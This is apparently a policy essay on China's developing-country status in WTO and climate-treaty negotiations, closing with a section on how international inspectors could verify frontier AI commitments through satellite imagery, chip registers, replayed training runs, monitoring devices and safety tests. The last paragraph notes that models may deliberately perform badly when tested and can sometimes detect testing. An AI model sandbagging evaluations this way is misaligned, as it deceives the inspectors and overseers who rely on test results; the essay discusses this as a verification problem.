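A member that declares itself developing can claim the provisions for developing countries in existing agreements, but in a new agreement it has nothing to claim until members have negotiated the terms. The WTO normally decides by consensus, so a government that objects to extra time for China can hold up the text. A February 2019 defence of self-declaration, published by the advocacy group Third World Network, accepts that members' status is "reflected in the bargaining process" before it enters the final rules. Cui likewise concluded that declaring itself developing gives a country little certainty of receiving SDT.

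### China's terms of accession

China applied to rejoin the WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, in 1986 and entered the WTO in 2001. During the negotiations, it said it was still a developing country and had a right to all the special treatment in the WTO's agreements. Low incomes supported its claim to be a developing country. In 1998, net income in the countryside averaged about $260 a year, and disposable income in the cities averaged about $655.

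But China already accounted for 3.4 per cent of world exports. According to the WTO's report on the negotiations, some members said that China's size, rapid growth and changing economic system called for a "pragmatic approach". They wanted to decide separately for each agreement what China needed.

China accepted terms that were often strict. It agreed to have no export subsidies on farm products from the day it joined the WTO, and to follow the rules on investment measures without using the article that provides for transition periods.

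Some terms of China's accession applied only to Chinese goods. Until the end of 2008, a member that believed Chinese textiles were disrupting its market could ask China for consultations. China then had to limit its shipments to 7.5 per cent above their recent level, or 6 per cent for wool products. A separate safeguard let members restrict other Chinese products after an investigation. Qin, a law professor at Wayne State University, calls China's additional obligations "WTO-plus" and notes that some are in obscure provisions of the accession documents.

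China therefore joined as a developing country but took on some duties that even developed members did not have. Existing members had a lot of leverage because China needed their agreement to join. They also stated that its commitments applied only to China and would not affect other negotiations. This gave other developing countries less reason to fear that they would face similar demands, a fear that delegates later expressed in Nairobi.

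### The ceiling on farm support

China's terms on farm subsidies fall between those for developed and developing members. The WTO limits support that distorts trade, such as guaranteed prices that encourage farmers to grow more, but exempts small amounts, measured as a share of the value of production. The Loop gives the ceiling for this exemption as 5 per cent for developed members and 10 per cent for developing ones. China's is 8.5 per cent, as paragraph 235 of the WTO's report on its accession confirms. The percentage applies to support for each product and, separately, to general support for farming.

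China's tables for the negotiations listed its total past trade-distorting support as zero, so it had no historical allowance to use on top of the exemption.

The difference between China and other developing members is larger than 1.5 percentage points because China must count certain subsidies that Article 6.2 of the Agreement on Agriculture lets the others leave out of the calculation. These subsidies include some help with investment and with seed or fertiliser for poor farmers.

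Suppose a country grows a crop worth 100 billion yuan. Its government spends 6 billion yuan supporting the crop's price and another 4 billion on Article 6.2 subsidies for it. Most developing members would count only the 6 billion, which is below their limit of 10 billion. China would have to count all 10 billion and would exceed its limit of 8.5 billion.

China's farm sector is so large that the 8.5 per cent ceiling still allows it to spend a great deal. *China at the Crossroads*, a discussion paper from the Indian research institute RIS, calls China one of the world's largest providers of farm subsidies, with reported support of nearly $210 billion in 2022. Some of that money does not count towards the ceiling. After WTO rulings against it, including one in a dispute the United States brought over grain price support, China moved its spending towards types of support that the rules treat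 more leniently.

### The American demand of 2019

The United States' *Self Declared Development Status Risks Institutional Irrelevance* (2019) objected that a few developed countries had to follow all the WTO's rules while everyone else had to follow only some. It argued that self-declaration had badly damaged negotiations, because other members had little reason to make concessions if a large exporter could demand the same exemptions as a small, poor country. It also argued that the poorest countries lost out, because help designed for them was worth less if their biggest competitors received it too.

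The United States proposed that a member should stop using SDT in current and future negotiations if it met any one of four conditions:

- it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, or had applied to join;
- it belonged to the G20, a group of large economies;
- the World Bank classed it as high-income;
- it accounted for at least 0.5 per cent of world trade in goods.

China met the conditions on G20 membership and trade, so its average income made no difference. The proposal used general criteria rather than singling out China, which avoided a weakness of the later American attempt in Nairobi. But it would also have ended new SDT for India, a much poorer member of the G20. In 2026, the United States was still trying to get members to agree on criteria.

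Between March 2019 and March 2020, Brazil, Singapore, South Korea and Costa Rica announced that they would forgo special and differential treatment (SDT) in current and future negotiations while keeping their developing-country status. In testimony to the US House Ways and Means Committee, Shaw (2026) credits American pressure for the first three decisions, which the timing makes plausible. The decisions also gave China a precedent for meeting much of the American demand without calling itself developed.

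China at first publicly resisted pressure to declare itself developed. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in 2019 that such demands were a form of inequality. The same year, President Trump said the United States had "never accepted China's claim to developing-country status".

In practice, China was more flexible. In 2022, WTO members made it easier for developing countries to produce COVID-19 vaccines without the patent holders' consent. The decision encouraged developing countries that could already make the vaccines to promise not to use it, and China made that promise. In other talks, including those on fisheries subsidies, China sometimes asked for leeway under special and differential treatment (SDT), according to Lenk.

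### What China announced in 2025

Premier Li Qiang announced the change in New York on 23 September 2025, at a meeting China held during the UN General Assembly. Xinhua's *China will not seek new special, differential treatment in WTO negotiations* (2025) reports that he said China "will not seek any new special and differential treatment" in current and future WTO negotiations. In the same sentence, he called China "a responsible major developing country".

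The decision applied only to new special treatment. Li Yihong, then the senior diplomat at China's WTO mission, told reporters in Geneva the next day that it did not affect China's rights under existing agreements. Xinhua's *China's decision not to seek new special treatment at WTO* (2025) also reported her saying that it did not affect China's rights in other international forums. China could therefore keep its 8.5 per cent ceiling on farm support and its developing-country terms in climate and ozone treaties.

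She said China "will always be a developing country", according to AP's *China gives up developing-country benefits to boost WTO* (2025). Like Xi Jinping in 2024, she did not tie this status to any level of income. She described the status and the special treatment as "related but distinct". Some coverage confused the two. For example, TRT World's *Why did China give up the title of 'developing country'?* wrongly reported that China had given up the status.

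The announcement leaves unclear how China's pledge applies to negotiations that reopen old rules, such as members' discussions of new limits on farm support. If members lowered every country's ceiling but offered developing countries a smaller cut, China could not ask for the smaller cut without breaking its pledge. But it could argue that keeping its present ceiling of 8.5 per cent was an existing right rather than a new request.

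In a footnote to its March 2026 paper, the United States also says that China's offer to forgo SDT in current negotiations was conditional and excluded certain provisions or understandings. The footnote does not identify those provisions or understandings. Xinhua's short report of Li Qiang's speech mentions no conditions.

### Why China did it

Chinese officials presented the decision as help for a trading system under attack. Vice Commerce Minister Li Chenggang said that China had enjoyed SDT as a legitimate right since 2001 but wanted to support the WTO at a time of trade wars and protectionism. He did not name the United States. *China safeguards multilateral trade, advances GDI* (2025), from the Chinese trade promotion body CCPIT, also quotes Cong Yi, a professor in Tianjin, as saying that China was willing to leave more resources to countries in greater need.

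China had more self-interested reasons as well. American tariffs were pushing its exports towards Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia, where they were starting to meet resistance, according to Bloomberg's *China to stop claiming special WTO benefits that rankled U.S* (2025). China was also seeking a trade deal with Trump, who had long complained about its developing-country status.

Giving up new benefits answered part of the American complaint and let China present itself as a developing country making a sacrifice for the others. Li Yihong stressed that the decision applied only to China, and that China would defend other developing countries' right to ask for special and differential treatment (SDT). Lenk thinks that keeping the status also reduced the risk that those countries would feel isolated.

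### Too little, too late?

WTO Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala called the announcement "a pivotal moment for the WTO". She said the American response was positive, but that the Americans had also told her it was "about time".

The United States had wanted China to renounce SDT completely, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters. After China formally presented its decision to the WTO's General Council in October 2025, the American delegation said that China had acted only when there was "hardly anything left to lose", because WTO negotiations had broken down (Monicken, 2025, *U.S. criticizes China's forgoing of developing country benefits*). The delegation blamed the breakdown partly on China's "abuse" of its status.

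Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, also expected "little practical effect", because the WTO had no real negotiating agenda and was reforming slowly. Lenk thinks the concession was more substantial, and that China lost a tactical advantage and would face stricter requirements for its farms, factories and services in future agreements.

These two assessments are compatible, since China gives something up under the pledge only if members negotiate new agreements. Lenk adds that it is disputed how much SDT claims have changed the outcome of past negotiations.

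### The dispute after the announcement

The argument over who should qualify for SDT continued after China's decision. In a December paper, the United States (2025) called it "unacceptable for significant players in the trading system to benefit from preferential treatment". It did not propose abolishing SDT and accepted that the least developed countries might need some flexibility, but it wanted SDT to prepare countries to follow the same rules as everyone else.

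In its March 2026 paper, the United States added a second test. Members would agree on general criteria for losing special and differential treatment (SDT), then add criteria for particular agreements where necessary. The United States gave the example of an industry whose dominant producers are lower-middle-income countries. General criteria might leave those producers eligible for SDT, and no other country would accept obligations that the dominant producers did not share. This approach would consider a country's position in the industry under negotiation as well as the size or wealth of its whole economy.

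Other members questioned whether SDT was the main problem. At a WTO meeting in 2026, Brazil appears to have argued that major economies disrupted trade far more by invoking national security, according to Third World Network. The United States decides for itself what its essential security requires, much as developing countries declare their own status. In its December paper, it rejected the comparison, arguing that governments can measure development, while security is a matter of judgement. The distinction is reasonable, but it does not address Brazil's point about which exception does more damage.

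Trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 to 30 March 2026. According to the Geneva Graduate Institute, the United States blamed self-declaration for the WTO's dysfunction, and China replied that outside criteria would marginalise the most vulnerable members. China was still defending self-declaration six months after giving up new benefits for itself.

The conference ended without an overall declaration or agreement on its main priorities, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). The dispute over China's status does not seem to have been the immediate cause. The US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blames Brazil and Turkey for blocking an extension of the ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions. It says this also stopped a reform agenda that every member had endorsed.

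Ministers did agree on some smaller matters. They adopted decisions on SDT in the agreements on food safety and technical standards, according to China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM. IISD, a Canadian research institute, reported that they also renewed their commitment to negotiate further limits on fisheries subsidies. Those talks could test China's pledge in an area where it has asked for flexibility before.

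Members continued to discuss wider reform in Geneva, but by October they had little prospect of agreement, according to Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026). On 26 November, they considered two proposals on customs valuation and the balance of payments from a group of developing and least developed countries, according to the WTO's *Members consider pragmatic approaches to talks on special and differential treatment* (2026). China has promised not to seek any new flexibilities that those talks produce for developing countries.

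## From country lists to national pledges in climate treaties

The first climate treaties used lists of countries to set obligations, rather than letting each country declare its own status. The lists in the 1992 climate convention (UNFCCC) and the targets in the Kyoto Protocol left China free to increase its emissions. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, countries still take on different commitments, but each sets its own target, an approach called self-differentiation.

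### The lists of 1992

The convention has two lists. Annex I names the industrialised countries, including Russia and other former communist states. They had to adopt policies to limit their emissions, aiming to return them to 1990 levels by 2000. Annex II is a shorter list of the richer industrialised countries, which also had to provide funding to developing countries. China took on only the duties that all parties share, such as compiling an inventory of its emissions and drawing up a national programme.

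The convention also made how far developing countries carried out their commitments depend on money and technology from developed countries, much as the London Amendment to the Montreal Protocol had done two years earlier.

The parties were supposed to review the lists by the end of 1998, but Article 4.2(f) lets them move a country only "with the approval of the Party concerned". The climate convention therefore explicitly gives China the veto over reclassification that it claimed under the Montreal Protocol in 2023. The countries whose listing has changed wanted the change. Malta and Cyprus asked to join Annex I after joining the European Union, and the parties removed Turkey from Annex II in 2002 after it had argued for years that it was too poor to be listed there.

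In 1995 governments agreed in Berlin that their next agreement would add no new commitments for countries outside Annex I, and the Kyoto Protocol added none. In July 1997, before the negotiations had finished, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any agreement that set targets for developed countries without also setting commitments for developing ones in the same period. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it.

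The Kyoto Protocol brought China some money. Developed countries could meet part of their targets by buying credits for emission cuts in developing countries. Chinese factories could sell these credits while China's total emissions kept rising, and Chinese projects produced more than half of the credits in the protocol's first period, from 2008 to 2012.

### How the lists aged

These are approximate carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry, based on estimates by the Global Carbon Project, an international network of scientists:

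| | Total in 1990 (billion tonnes) | Total in 2023 (billion tonnes) | Per person in 1990 (tonnes) | Per person in 2023 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2.5 | 11.9 | 2 | 8 |
| United States | 5.1 | 4.9 | 20 | 14 |
| European Union (27 members) | 3.9 | 2.5 | 9 | 6 |

In 1990 China emitted about half as much as the United States. It overtook the United States in about 2006, and by 2023 emitted more than the United States and the EU together. Its emissions per person had also passed the EU's but were still about 40 per cent below the US level.

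The United States is still the largest historical emitter, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program notes, and China's total since 1850 has roughly caught up with the EU's. China can still argue that the United States owes more, but China has a much weaker case for the same status as countries that have hardly industrialised.

The lists had other oddities. Qatar, Singapore and South Korea were outside Annex I and had no Kyoto targets, while Ukraine was in Annex I and had one. The convention does not automatically move a country between lists when its income or emissions rise.

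Developed countries became less willing to accept targets that their competitors did not share. Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol, and Japan and Russia refused targets for its second period, from 2013 to 2020. The countries that accepted them produced less than 15 per cent of world emissions, so targets for the listed countries alone now covered too small a share.

### From Copenhagen to Paris

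The change began at the Copenhagen conference in December 2009. Developed countries offered cuts in their total emissions, and developing countries offered actions of their own choosing. Shortly before the conference, China said it would cut its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output by 40 to 45 per cent from the 2005 level by 2020, and called this a voluntary action.

The Copenhagen Accord listed pledges from developed and developing countries in separate appendices, but within one international document. Several countries objected to the way a small group of leaders had negotiated it, so the conference only "took note" of the text. In Durban two years later, governments decided to negotiate an agreement "applicable to all Parties". China agreed to this but did not accept that it would have the same duties as developed countries.

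Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping then announced their next targets together in Beijing on 12 November 2014, after months of private talks. The United States intended to cut its greenhouse gas emissions 26 to 28 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025. China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030 and said it would try to reach the peak earlier. It also planned to get about 20 per cent of its energy from non-fossil sources by 2030.

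The American target set a level of emissions, while the Chinese one set a date after which emissions would stop growing, without limiting how high they could rise first. But the joint announcement showed that China would put a limit of some kind on its total emissions without joining the group of developed countries, and that the United States would accept a Chinese target of a different kind from its own.

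The announcement also referred to "different national circumstances". A year later, the Paris Agreement repeated the phrase in Article 2.2, which adds "in the light of different national circumstances" to the 1992 convention's principle of common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities.

The added words made it easier to argue that a country's duties should change as it grows richer or emits more. This gave the United States a way to move beyond the 1992 lists. China could point out that the original principle remained and that its own circumstances included lower average incomes and a shorter history of heavy emissions. The phrase let both governments sign without settling which was right, and they have continued to disagree. At the 2026 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, the main negotiating group of developing countries, the G77 and China, quoted the same words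 while arguing that developed countries had a legal duty to pay (Raman, 2026, *Climate Finance Work Programme must focus on implementing article 9.1*).

Article 4.4 of the Paris Agreement retains some of the distinction between developed and developing countries on cutting emissions. Developed countries "should continue taking the lead" with absolute targets for their whole economies. Developing countries should keep doing more and "are encouraged to move over time" towards economy-wide targets. The agreement does not say which countries are developed, set a date for the move or penalise countries that fail to make it.

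The Paris Agreement says that developed countries "should" take the lead with emissions targets. The last draft said "shall", which would have made the targets a legal duty and could have forced Obama to ask the Senate for approval. The American delegation objected, and the secretariat announced the change to "should" as a technical correction.

The binding duties are mostly procedural. Every party has to submit a pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and take domestic measures towards it. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *UN Climate Change Conference* (2025), parties submit successively more ambitious pledges every five years, and all report under a common framework. They also review their collective progress every five years. A country that misses its own target does not automatically break the treaty.

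### What China has pledged

China's main pledges on emissions have become stricter in form:

| Announced | Pledge |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Cut carbon dioxide per unit of output by 40–45 per cent from 2005 to 2020 |
| 2014–15 | Cut it by 60–65 per cent from 2005 to 2030, and reach peak emissions around 2030 |
| 2020–21 | Cut it by more than 65 per cent from 2005 to 2030, peak before 2030 and reach carbon neutrality before 2060 |
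| 2025 | Cut net emissions of all greenhouse gases by 7–10 per cent from their peak by 2035 |

An intensity target limits emissions per unit of output, so total emissions can rise as long as the economy grows faster. If an economy triples in size while its emissions per unit of output fall by half, its total emissions rise by 50 per cent. China's government reported that intensity fell by 48.4 per cent between 2005 and 2020, more than it had pledged, but total emissions grew by well over half.

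Xi announced the 2035 pledge by video to a UN climate summit on 24 September 2025, the day after Li Qiang's announcement on the WTO. It was China's first promise to reduce its emissions by a stated amount, and the first to cover all greenhouse gases and the whole economy. In 2023 the parties to the Paris Agreement had encouraged all countries to do exactly this in their next pledges. China also promised to:

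- get more than 30 per cent of its energy from sources other than fossil fuels;
- expand wind and solar capacity to more than six times the 2020 level, aiming for 3,600 gigawatts;
- increase the volume of wood in its forests to more than 24 billion cubic metres.

China pledged a cut from a peak whose level it did not state. A 10 per cent cut from a peak of 15 billion tonnes leaves 13.5 billion, while a 7 per cent cut from a peak of 14 billion leaves about 13 billion, so the smaller percentage would do more for the climate. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries a similar advantage by basing their cuts on consumption in future years.

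Outside analysts found the pledge weak. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a research group in Finland, had argued before the announcement that China could and should cut its emissions by about 30 per cent by 2035. Climate Action Tracker, an independent project that grades governments' climate policies and targets, rated China's "highly insufficient" overall, the second-lowest of its five grades. It expected China to meet the 2035 target with existing policies. The EU's climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, called the pledge "clearly disappointing", although EU governments had not yet agreed on a 2035 target of their own.

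Even a 10 per cent cut by 2035 would leave nine-tenths of the reduction for the 25 years to 2060. But China tends to promise what it is confident of delivering. It reached its 2030 target of 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity in 2024. On carbon intensity, however, it fell behind the pace needed for its 2030 target after 2020, partly because heavy industry led its recovery from the pandemic. China's pledges are therefore a poor guide to how fast it will install solar panels, and they do not guarantee that its emissions will fall quickly.

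### Who pays

The Paris Agreement loosened the division between developed and developing countries much more on emissions than on finance. Article 9.1 obliges developed countries to provide finance to developing ones, as they already had to under the convention. Article 9.2 encourages other parties, including China, to give support voluntarily.

The Paris Agreement does not define which countries have to pay, so China and its partners still use the old list to decide who owes money, although it no longer determines who sets an emission target. Raman reports that the G77 and China group wants to discuss how the countries in Annex II should share the cost among themselves.

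When governments negotiated the $300 billion goal in Baku in 2024, developed countries wanted China and the rich Gulf states to contribute. Under the compromise they reached, the money can come "from a wide variety of sources", with developed countries taking the lead, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The decision encourages developing countries to contribute voluntarily and states that doing so does not affect their status. Parties may also count all the climate finance from multilateral development banks, in which China is a shareholder, so China's money can help meet the goal even though China is not required to contribute.

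China said in Baku that it had provided and mobilised $24.5 billion since 2016, which comes to about $3 billion a year, or 1 per cent of the new goal. The figure includes money that China mobilised from others, so the government's own spending was probably lower.

China continued to offer help on these terms in 2026. Yeni Şafak's *China urges greater support for developing nations at Antalya COP31* reports that Vice-President Han Zheng promised wider access to an AI-powered weather warning system, deeper cooperation through a solar programme for Africa and a leadership programme for the Global South. Its account of his speech in Antalya includes no sum of money.

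At the 2025 conference in Belém, Brazil (COP30), China and the other Like-Minded Developing Countries tried to turn attention back to Article 9.1 by asking for a separate agenda item on developed countries' duty to pay. Governments instead set up a two-year work programme on climate finance, "including" Article 9.1 but "in the context of Article 9 of the PA as a whole" (decision quoted in Palmuu, 2026, *Climate finance work programme successfully secured over 2027-2028*). This wording let developing countries cite the duty in Article 9.1 and developed countries cite the voluntary contributions in Article 9.2.

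The argument resumed at the Antalya conference (COP31) in November 2026. Beforehand, Li Gao, head of the Chinese delegation, called for road maps showing how developed countries would deliver the $300 billion, according to China Daily's *Beijing calls for actionable climate finance road maps* (2026). The EU objected to giving the climate finance work programme its own agenda item, but the conference included it, as Down To Earth's *COP31 adopts climate finance work programme* reported. The BASIC group (Brazil, South Africa, India and China) wanted the programme to focus on developed countries, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 12 November 2026* (2026).

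Developed countries pressed for "new contributors" and a wider "contributor base". Switzerland proposed separate work on this and on Article 9.2. A draft of 14 November focused the programme on Article 9.1 but kept language on broadening the contributor base, according to Asianet Newsable's *COP31 Finance Talks Stall as Developing Nations Seek Clear Rules*. Palmuu, who writes for Third World Network, saw these moves as an attempt to put developing countries' voluntary support on a par with developed countries' obligations. Developed countries could answer that China, the world's second-largest economy, should not be able to treat its contribution as voluntary indefinitely.

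The conference did not choose between them. The programme will run through 2027 and 2028 under two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and still covers the whole of Article 9. The decision sets deadlines for the discussions but provides no new money, as Libnanews' *COP31* points out. Palmuu counts the decision as a win for developing countries because some developed countries had wanted no text at all, but it falls far short of the decision on carrying out Article 9.1 that the G77 and China wanted.

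A broader political agreement, the Antalya pact, failed after the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected a text that lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). China was prepared to support the text. ABC Color's *China, dispuesta a apoyar el borrador de la COP31* (2026) reported that its delegate had concerns about parts of it but wanted to send a positive signal about cooperation. The draft would have required little of China, so its support is stronger evidence that it wanted to appear constructive than that it was willing to accept new duties.

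### American withdrawal and Chinese discretion

The United States left the Paris Agreement under the first Trump administration, rejoined in February 2021, and left again on 27 January 2026. It has also given notice that it will leave the 1992 convention, which no other country has done, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*. It remains a party to the convention until the withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the official notice, United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7* (2026).

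The United States' departure will remove the largest economy from the group of countries that have to pay. This will give the remaining developed countries more reason to ask China for money, but it will strengthen China's complaint that developed countries do not keep their promises. The departure also shows that meeting American objections to China's status does not guarantee that the United States will stay in an agreement. The United States wanted an agreement that applied to China as well, and it left the Paris Agreement even though that agreement did.

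Self-differentiation drew a commitment from China that the lists could not. China had no target under Kyoto, but it has since promised an absolute cut in emissions, without ever agreeing that it was a developed country. It is hard to know how much of this the Paris Agreement caused. China also wanted cleaner air and more secure energy supplies, and it has a huge industry selling solar panels, batteries and electric cars. The agreement gave it regular occasions to turn its domestic plans into international promises.

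The weakness is that each government chooses how much to do. In its 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice said that parties' discretion is limited and that their pledges must reflect their highest possible ambition. But no body under the Paris Agreement can reject a pledge that falls short. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, most countries submitted their most recent pledges late, and together the pledges are still too weak to meet the agreement's goals.

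Other parties can only apply pressure. In Belém, an alliance of small island states proposed asking every country that had pledged a range to move to the higher end, which for China would mean 10 per cent instead of 7. The Like-Minded Developing Countries asked developed countries to reach net zero by 2030 and leave more room for others to emit. In Antalya, governments could not agree on further guidance about the features of national pledges and postponed the matter to their next session (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026, *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*).

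The same freedom could make an AI agreement easier for Beijing to sign. China could choose its own rules for testing models or securing their weights, and tighten them later without changing its developing-country status. But weak pledges would be more dangerous in AI than in climate. Every tonne of carbon dioxide a country avoids emitting reduces warming a little, even if another country does less than it should. If a country chose a low security standard and thieves stole a dangerous model from one of its laboratories, careful testing elsewhere would not make that model safer.

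## Reporting flexibility and the verification of AI commitments

At the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009, the United States wanted outsiders to check whether China was keeping its new pledge on carbon intensity. China refused. Its negotiators argued that China had made the pledge voluntarily and would pay for it itself, so foreign checks would violate its sovereignty.

On 17 December, Hillary Clinton, then US Secretary of State, said the United States would help raise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020, but only if all major economies agreed to make their actions transparent. President Obama told the conference the next day that a deal without such accountability would be "empty words on a page".

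The Copenhagen Accord was a compromise under which developing countries would verify the actions they funded themselves and report the results every two years. Foreign experts could analyse these reports and ask about them, under guidelines that protected national sovereignty. Only actions that received international support would be verified internationally.

China was slow to use the new system. Its first biennial report was due in December 2014, but it did not submit it until 12 January 2017, according to the UNFCCC secretariat. Experts analysed the report in Bonn that May, and other governments discussed it with China in December 2018. By then the report's emissions data, from 2012, were six years old.

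### Flexibility under the Paris Agreement

Article 13 of the Paris Agreement put developed and developing countries under one reporting system. Every two years, each party submits a transparency report with an inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions and an account of its progress towards its pledge. A team of experts reviews the report, and other governments can then question the country about it.

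The agreement allows developing countries flexibility, meaning lighter rules, if they need it "in the light of their capacities". The least developed countries and small island states can submit the information at their discretion, but China belongs to neither group.

Governments adopted the detailed rules, UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018), in Decision 18/CMA.1. Each developing country decides for itself whether it needs flexibility. A country that uses it must identify the rule it is relaxing, briefly explain what capacity it lacks and estimate when that capacity will improve. Reviewers "shall not review" the country's decision to use flexibility, or whether it could have managed without it.

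China therefore has more protection here than at the WTO, where other members can contest a claim to special treatment. But it cannot decide how far to relax a rule. The 2018 decision specifies where flexibility is available and usually sets a minimum that still applies. These are some of the main provisions, with what China did in its first report:

| | Standard rule | With flexibility | China's first report |
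|---|---|---|---|
| Share of emissions that "key categories" must cover | 95 per cent | No lower than 85 per cent | Flexibility not used |
| Gases | Seven | At least three, plus others in some cases | Six |
| Years covered | Every year from 1990 | The pledge's reference year, and every year from at least 2020 | 2005, 2020 and 2021 |
| Latest year covered | Two years before submission | Three years before | Three years before |
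| Sources small enough to leave out | Below 0.05 per cent of national emissions or 500,000 tonnes, whichever is lower | Below 0.1 per cent or 1 million tonnes, whichever is lower | Used for some industrial gases |
| Plan for checking data quality | Required | Encouraged | Checks but no plan |

Key categories are the biggest sources of emissions, and countries should estimate them with more detailed methods. A country normally ranks its sources by size and counts down the list until it reaches 95 per cent of total emissions. With flexibility it can stop at 85 per cent, which leaves fewer sources to estimate in detail, but it still has to report the others.

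The rule on small sources matters more for a country of China's size. *Facilitative Multilateral Consideration of Progress* (Chen, 2026), a presentation to other governments, put China's net emissions in 2021 at about 13 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. A tenth of a per cent of that is 13 million tonnes, so the lower limit of 1 million tonnes applies. If the rule set only a percentage, the largest emitter could leave out larger sources than any other country could.

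Countries also lose some flexibility as their reporting improves. A country that has reported a gas before has to keep reporting it, so China cannot go back to reporting only the minimum of three gases.

### What China left out

The Government of China's *The People's Republic of China First Biennial Transparency Report on Climate Change* (2024) addresses each of these provisions. The missing gas was nitrogen trifluoride, which manufacturers use to clean equipment for making chips and flat screens. China said it had no basic statistics on the gas. It also lacked the records for an annual series from 1990, and its statistics came out too slowly to report on 2022.

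The rules require an estimate of when each problem will improve, but China gave no dates. For nitrogen trifluoride, it planned to improve its data collection and then "determine whether to report" the gas.

Many developing countries struggle to prepare these reports. A UNFCCC (2026) paper describes shortages of data and technical skills, and many governments said their first reports took a lot of time and money. China had far more resources. Its report involved 32 ministries and departments and more than 300 experts, according to *Introduction of Chinese First BTR and Expert Review*, a presentation by Gao, Ma and other members of the team that prepared it. China also had support from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund that helps developing countries prepare their reports.

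The missing records from 1990 are a fairly convincing reason for flexibility. China had compiled inventories for 1994 and several later years, but turning those into a consistent annual series would require data that perhaps nobody collected at the time.

China's explanation for using three-year-old data is weaker. In the UNFCCC's *A compilation of questions to – and answers by – China* (2026), Japan asked which industries or statistics were causing the delay. China replied that it had a vast territory and a huge number of emission sources, and that government departments needed time to check the data. It did not name an industry. The European Union asked a similar question and received the same answer.

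Other governments could ask these questions even though the expert reviewers could not challenge China's use of flexibility. But China did not have to answer in detail, and nobody could take the flexibility away if its answer was poor.

In the report, China also recalculated its emissions for 2005, the base year for its carbon-intensity pledge, using newer data and methods. This raised the year's net total by about 430 million tonnes, or 6 per cent. A higher base-year figure can make later progress look better, although China also used the new methods for 2020 and 2021. Reviewers can examine a recalculation like this because it concerns the quality of the data, but they may not review a country's claim that it lacks capacity.

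### A review from Bonn

China also used flexibility in the review. Developing countries that need flexibility can have reviewers study their report from a central location instead of visiting the country. Experts reviewed China's report in Bonn from 15 to 19 September 2025 (UNFCCC, 2026). In the same week, another team was in Bangkok to review Thailand's. Reviewers also visited South Africa, Mexico and Kenya, but reviewed Brazil's and Indonesia's reports in Bonn.

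China is unlikely to have lacked the capacity to receive a few foreign experts for a week. Sovereignty may have been a reason, as it was in Copenhagen, but China may never have to explain why it chose a central review. The UNFCCC secretariat's *Proposed approaches for the BTR review issues* (2026) would let countries choose a central review without explaining a capacity problem.

The review was still serious. Gao and colleagues list seven reviewers, from Russia, Norway, Japan, El Salvador, Brazil, Cuba and Turkey, and say that China received more than 80 questions, some about information missing from the report. The Chinese team concluded that in future it should explain such gaps instead of "skipping" them.

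The reports have improved since Copenhagen. China's three reports under the earlier system each contained data that were five years old, and the first arrived two years late. Its first report under the Paris Agreement arrived on time, with data that were three years old. The common rules probably contributed, although China also needed better data for its own climate policies and its carbon market.

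Governments have to review the 2018 rules by 2028. *Assessing the Mandate for MPG Review* (2026), from the American climate policy institute C2ES, raises the question of how to update them without reopening sensitive parts of the negotiation. The ban on reviewing a country's capacity is likely to be one of those parts.

### Methods for checking AI commitments

To check compliance with frontier AI obligations, inspectors would need to know where the large data centres are, which of them are training frontier models, and whether developers had tested those models properly and reported serious incidents. Researchers have proposed methods for all of this, but some are much closer to being usable than others.

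Large data centres are the easiest to find because a site that uses hundreds of megawatts needs substations and cooling equipment that show up in satellite images. Analysts already combine these images with building permits and electricity records to estimate how much computing power a site has. Like the scientists who detected China's CFC-11 emissions, they do not need the host government's permission. But an image of a building cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering users' questions, and a developer could spread a training run across several smaller sites.

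Inspectors could also track the chips. Only a few companies make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could use an international register to trace each chip by serial number from the factory to a data centre, where they would check a random sample. A chip's replies to signals from servers in known places could help confirm its location, since the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. The basic technology exists, but nobody has set up the register. It would start with gaps, because companies have already sold or smuggled many chips without recording them this way, and it would also have to cover the chips China makes for itself.

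Checking a declared training run is harder. The developer could save copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the data and code it used between them. It would give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each record, so they could tell if anyone changed it later. The inspectors would choose a short stretch of training at random, repeat it and compare the result with the developer's saved copy.

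Researchers have tried versions of this on small models. For a frontier model, inspectors would need a lot of computing power and a secure site that both governments trusted. They would also have to allow for tiny numerical differences between machines doing the same calculation. Even a perfect match would not reveal a second run that the developer had kept secret, so inspectors would still have to find out what the rest of the developer's chips were doing.

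Monitoring devices could help verify AI commitments. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, so sensors on their network cables or power supplies might detect it. Some chips can already produce a signed statement about the software they are running. Companies designed this feature to protect customers' data in the cloud, and it may not withstand a government that owns the building and can take the machines apart. Most devices intended for treaty verification are still designs or early prototypes.

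Safety tests need less new technology. Government institutes in Britain and the United States already test some companies' models before release, with the companies' cooperation. Foreign inspectors would have to confirm that the model they tested was the one the company used. They would also have to consider whether the model had performed badly on purpose, since models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Researchers have no reliable way to rule this out.

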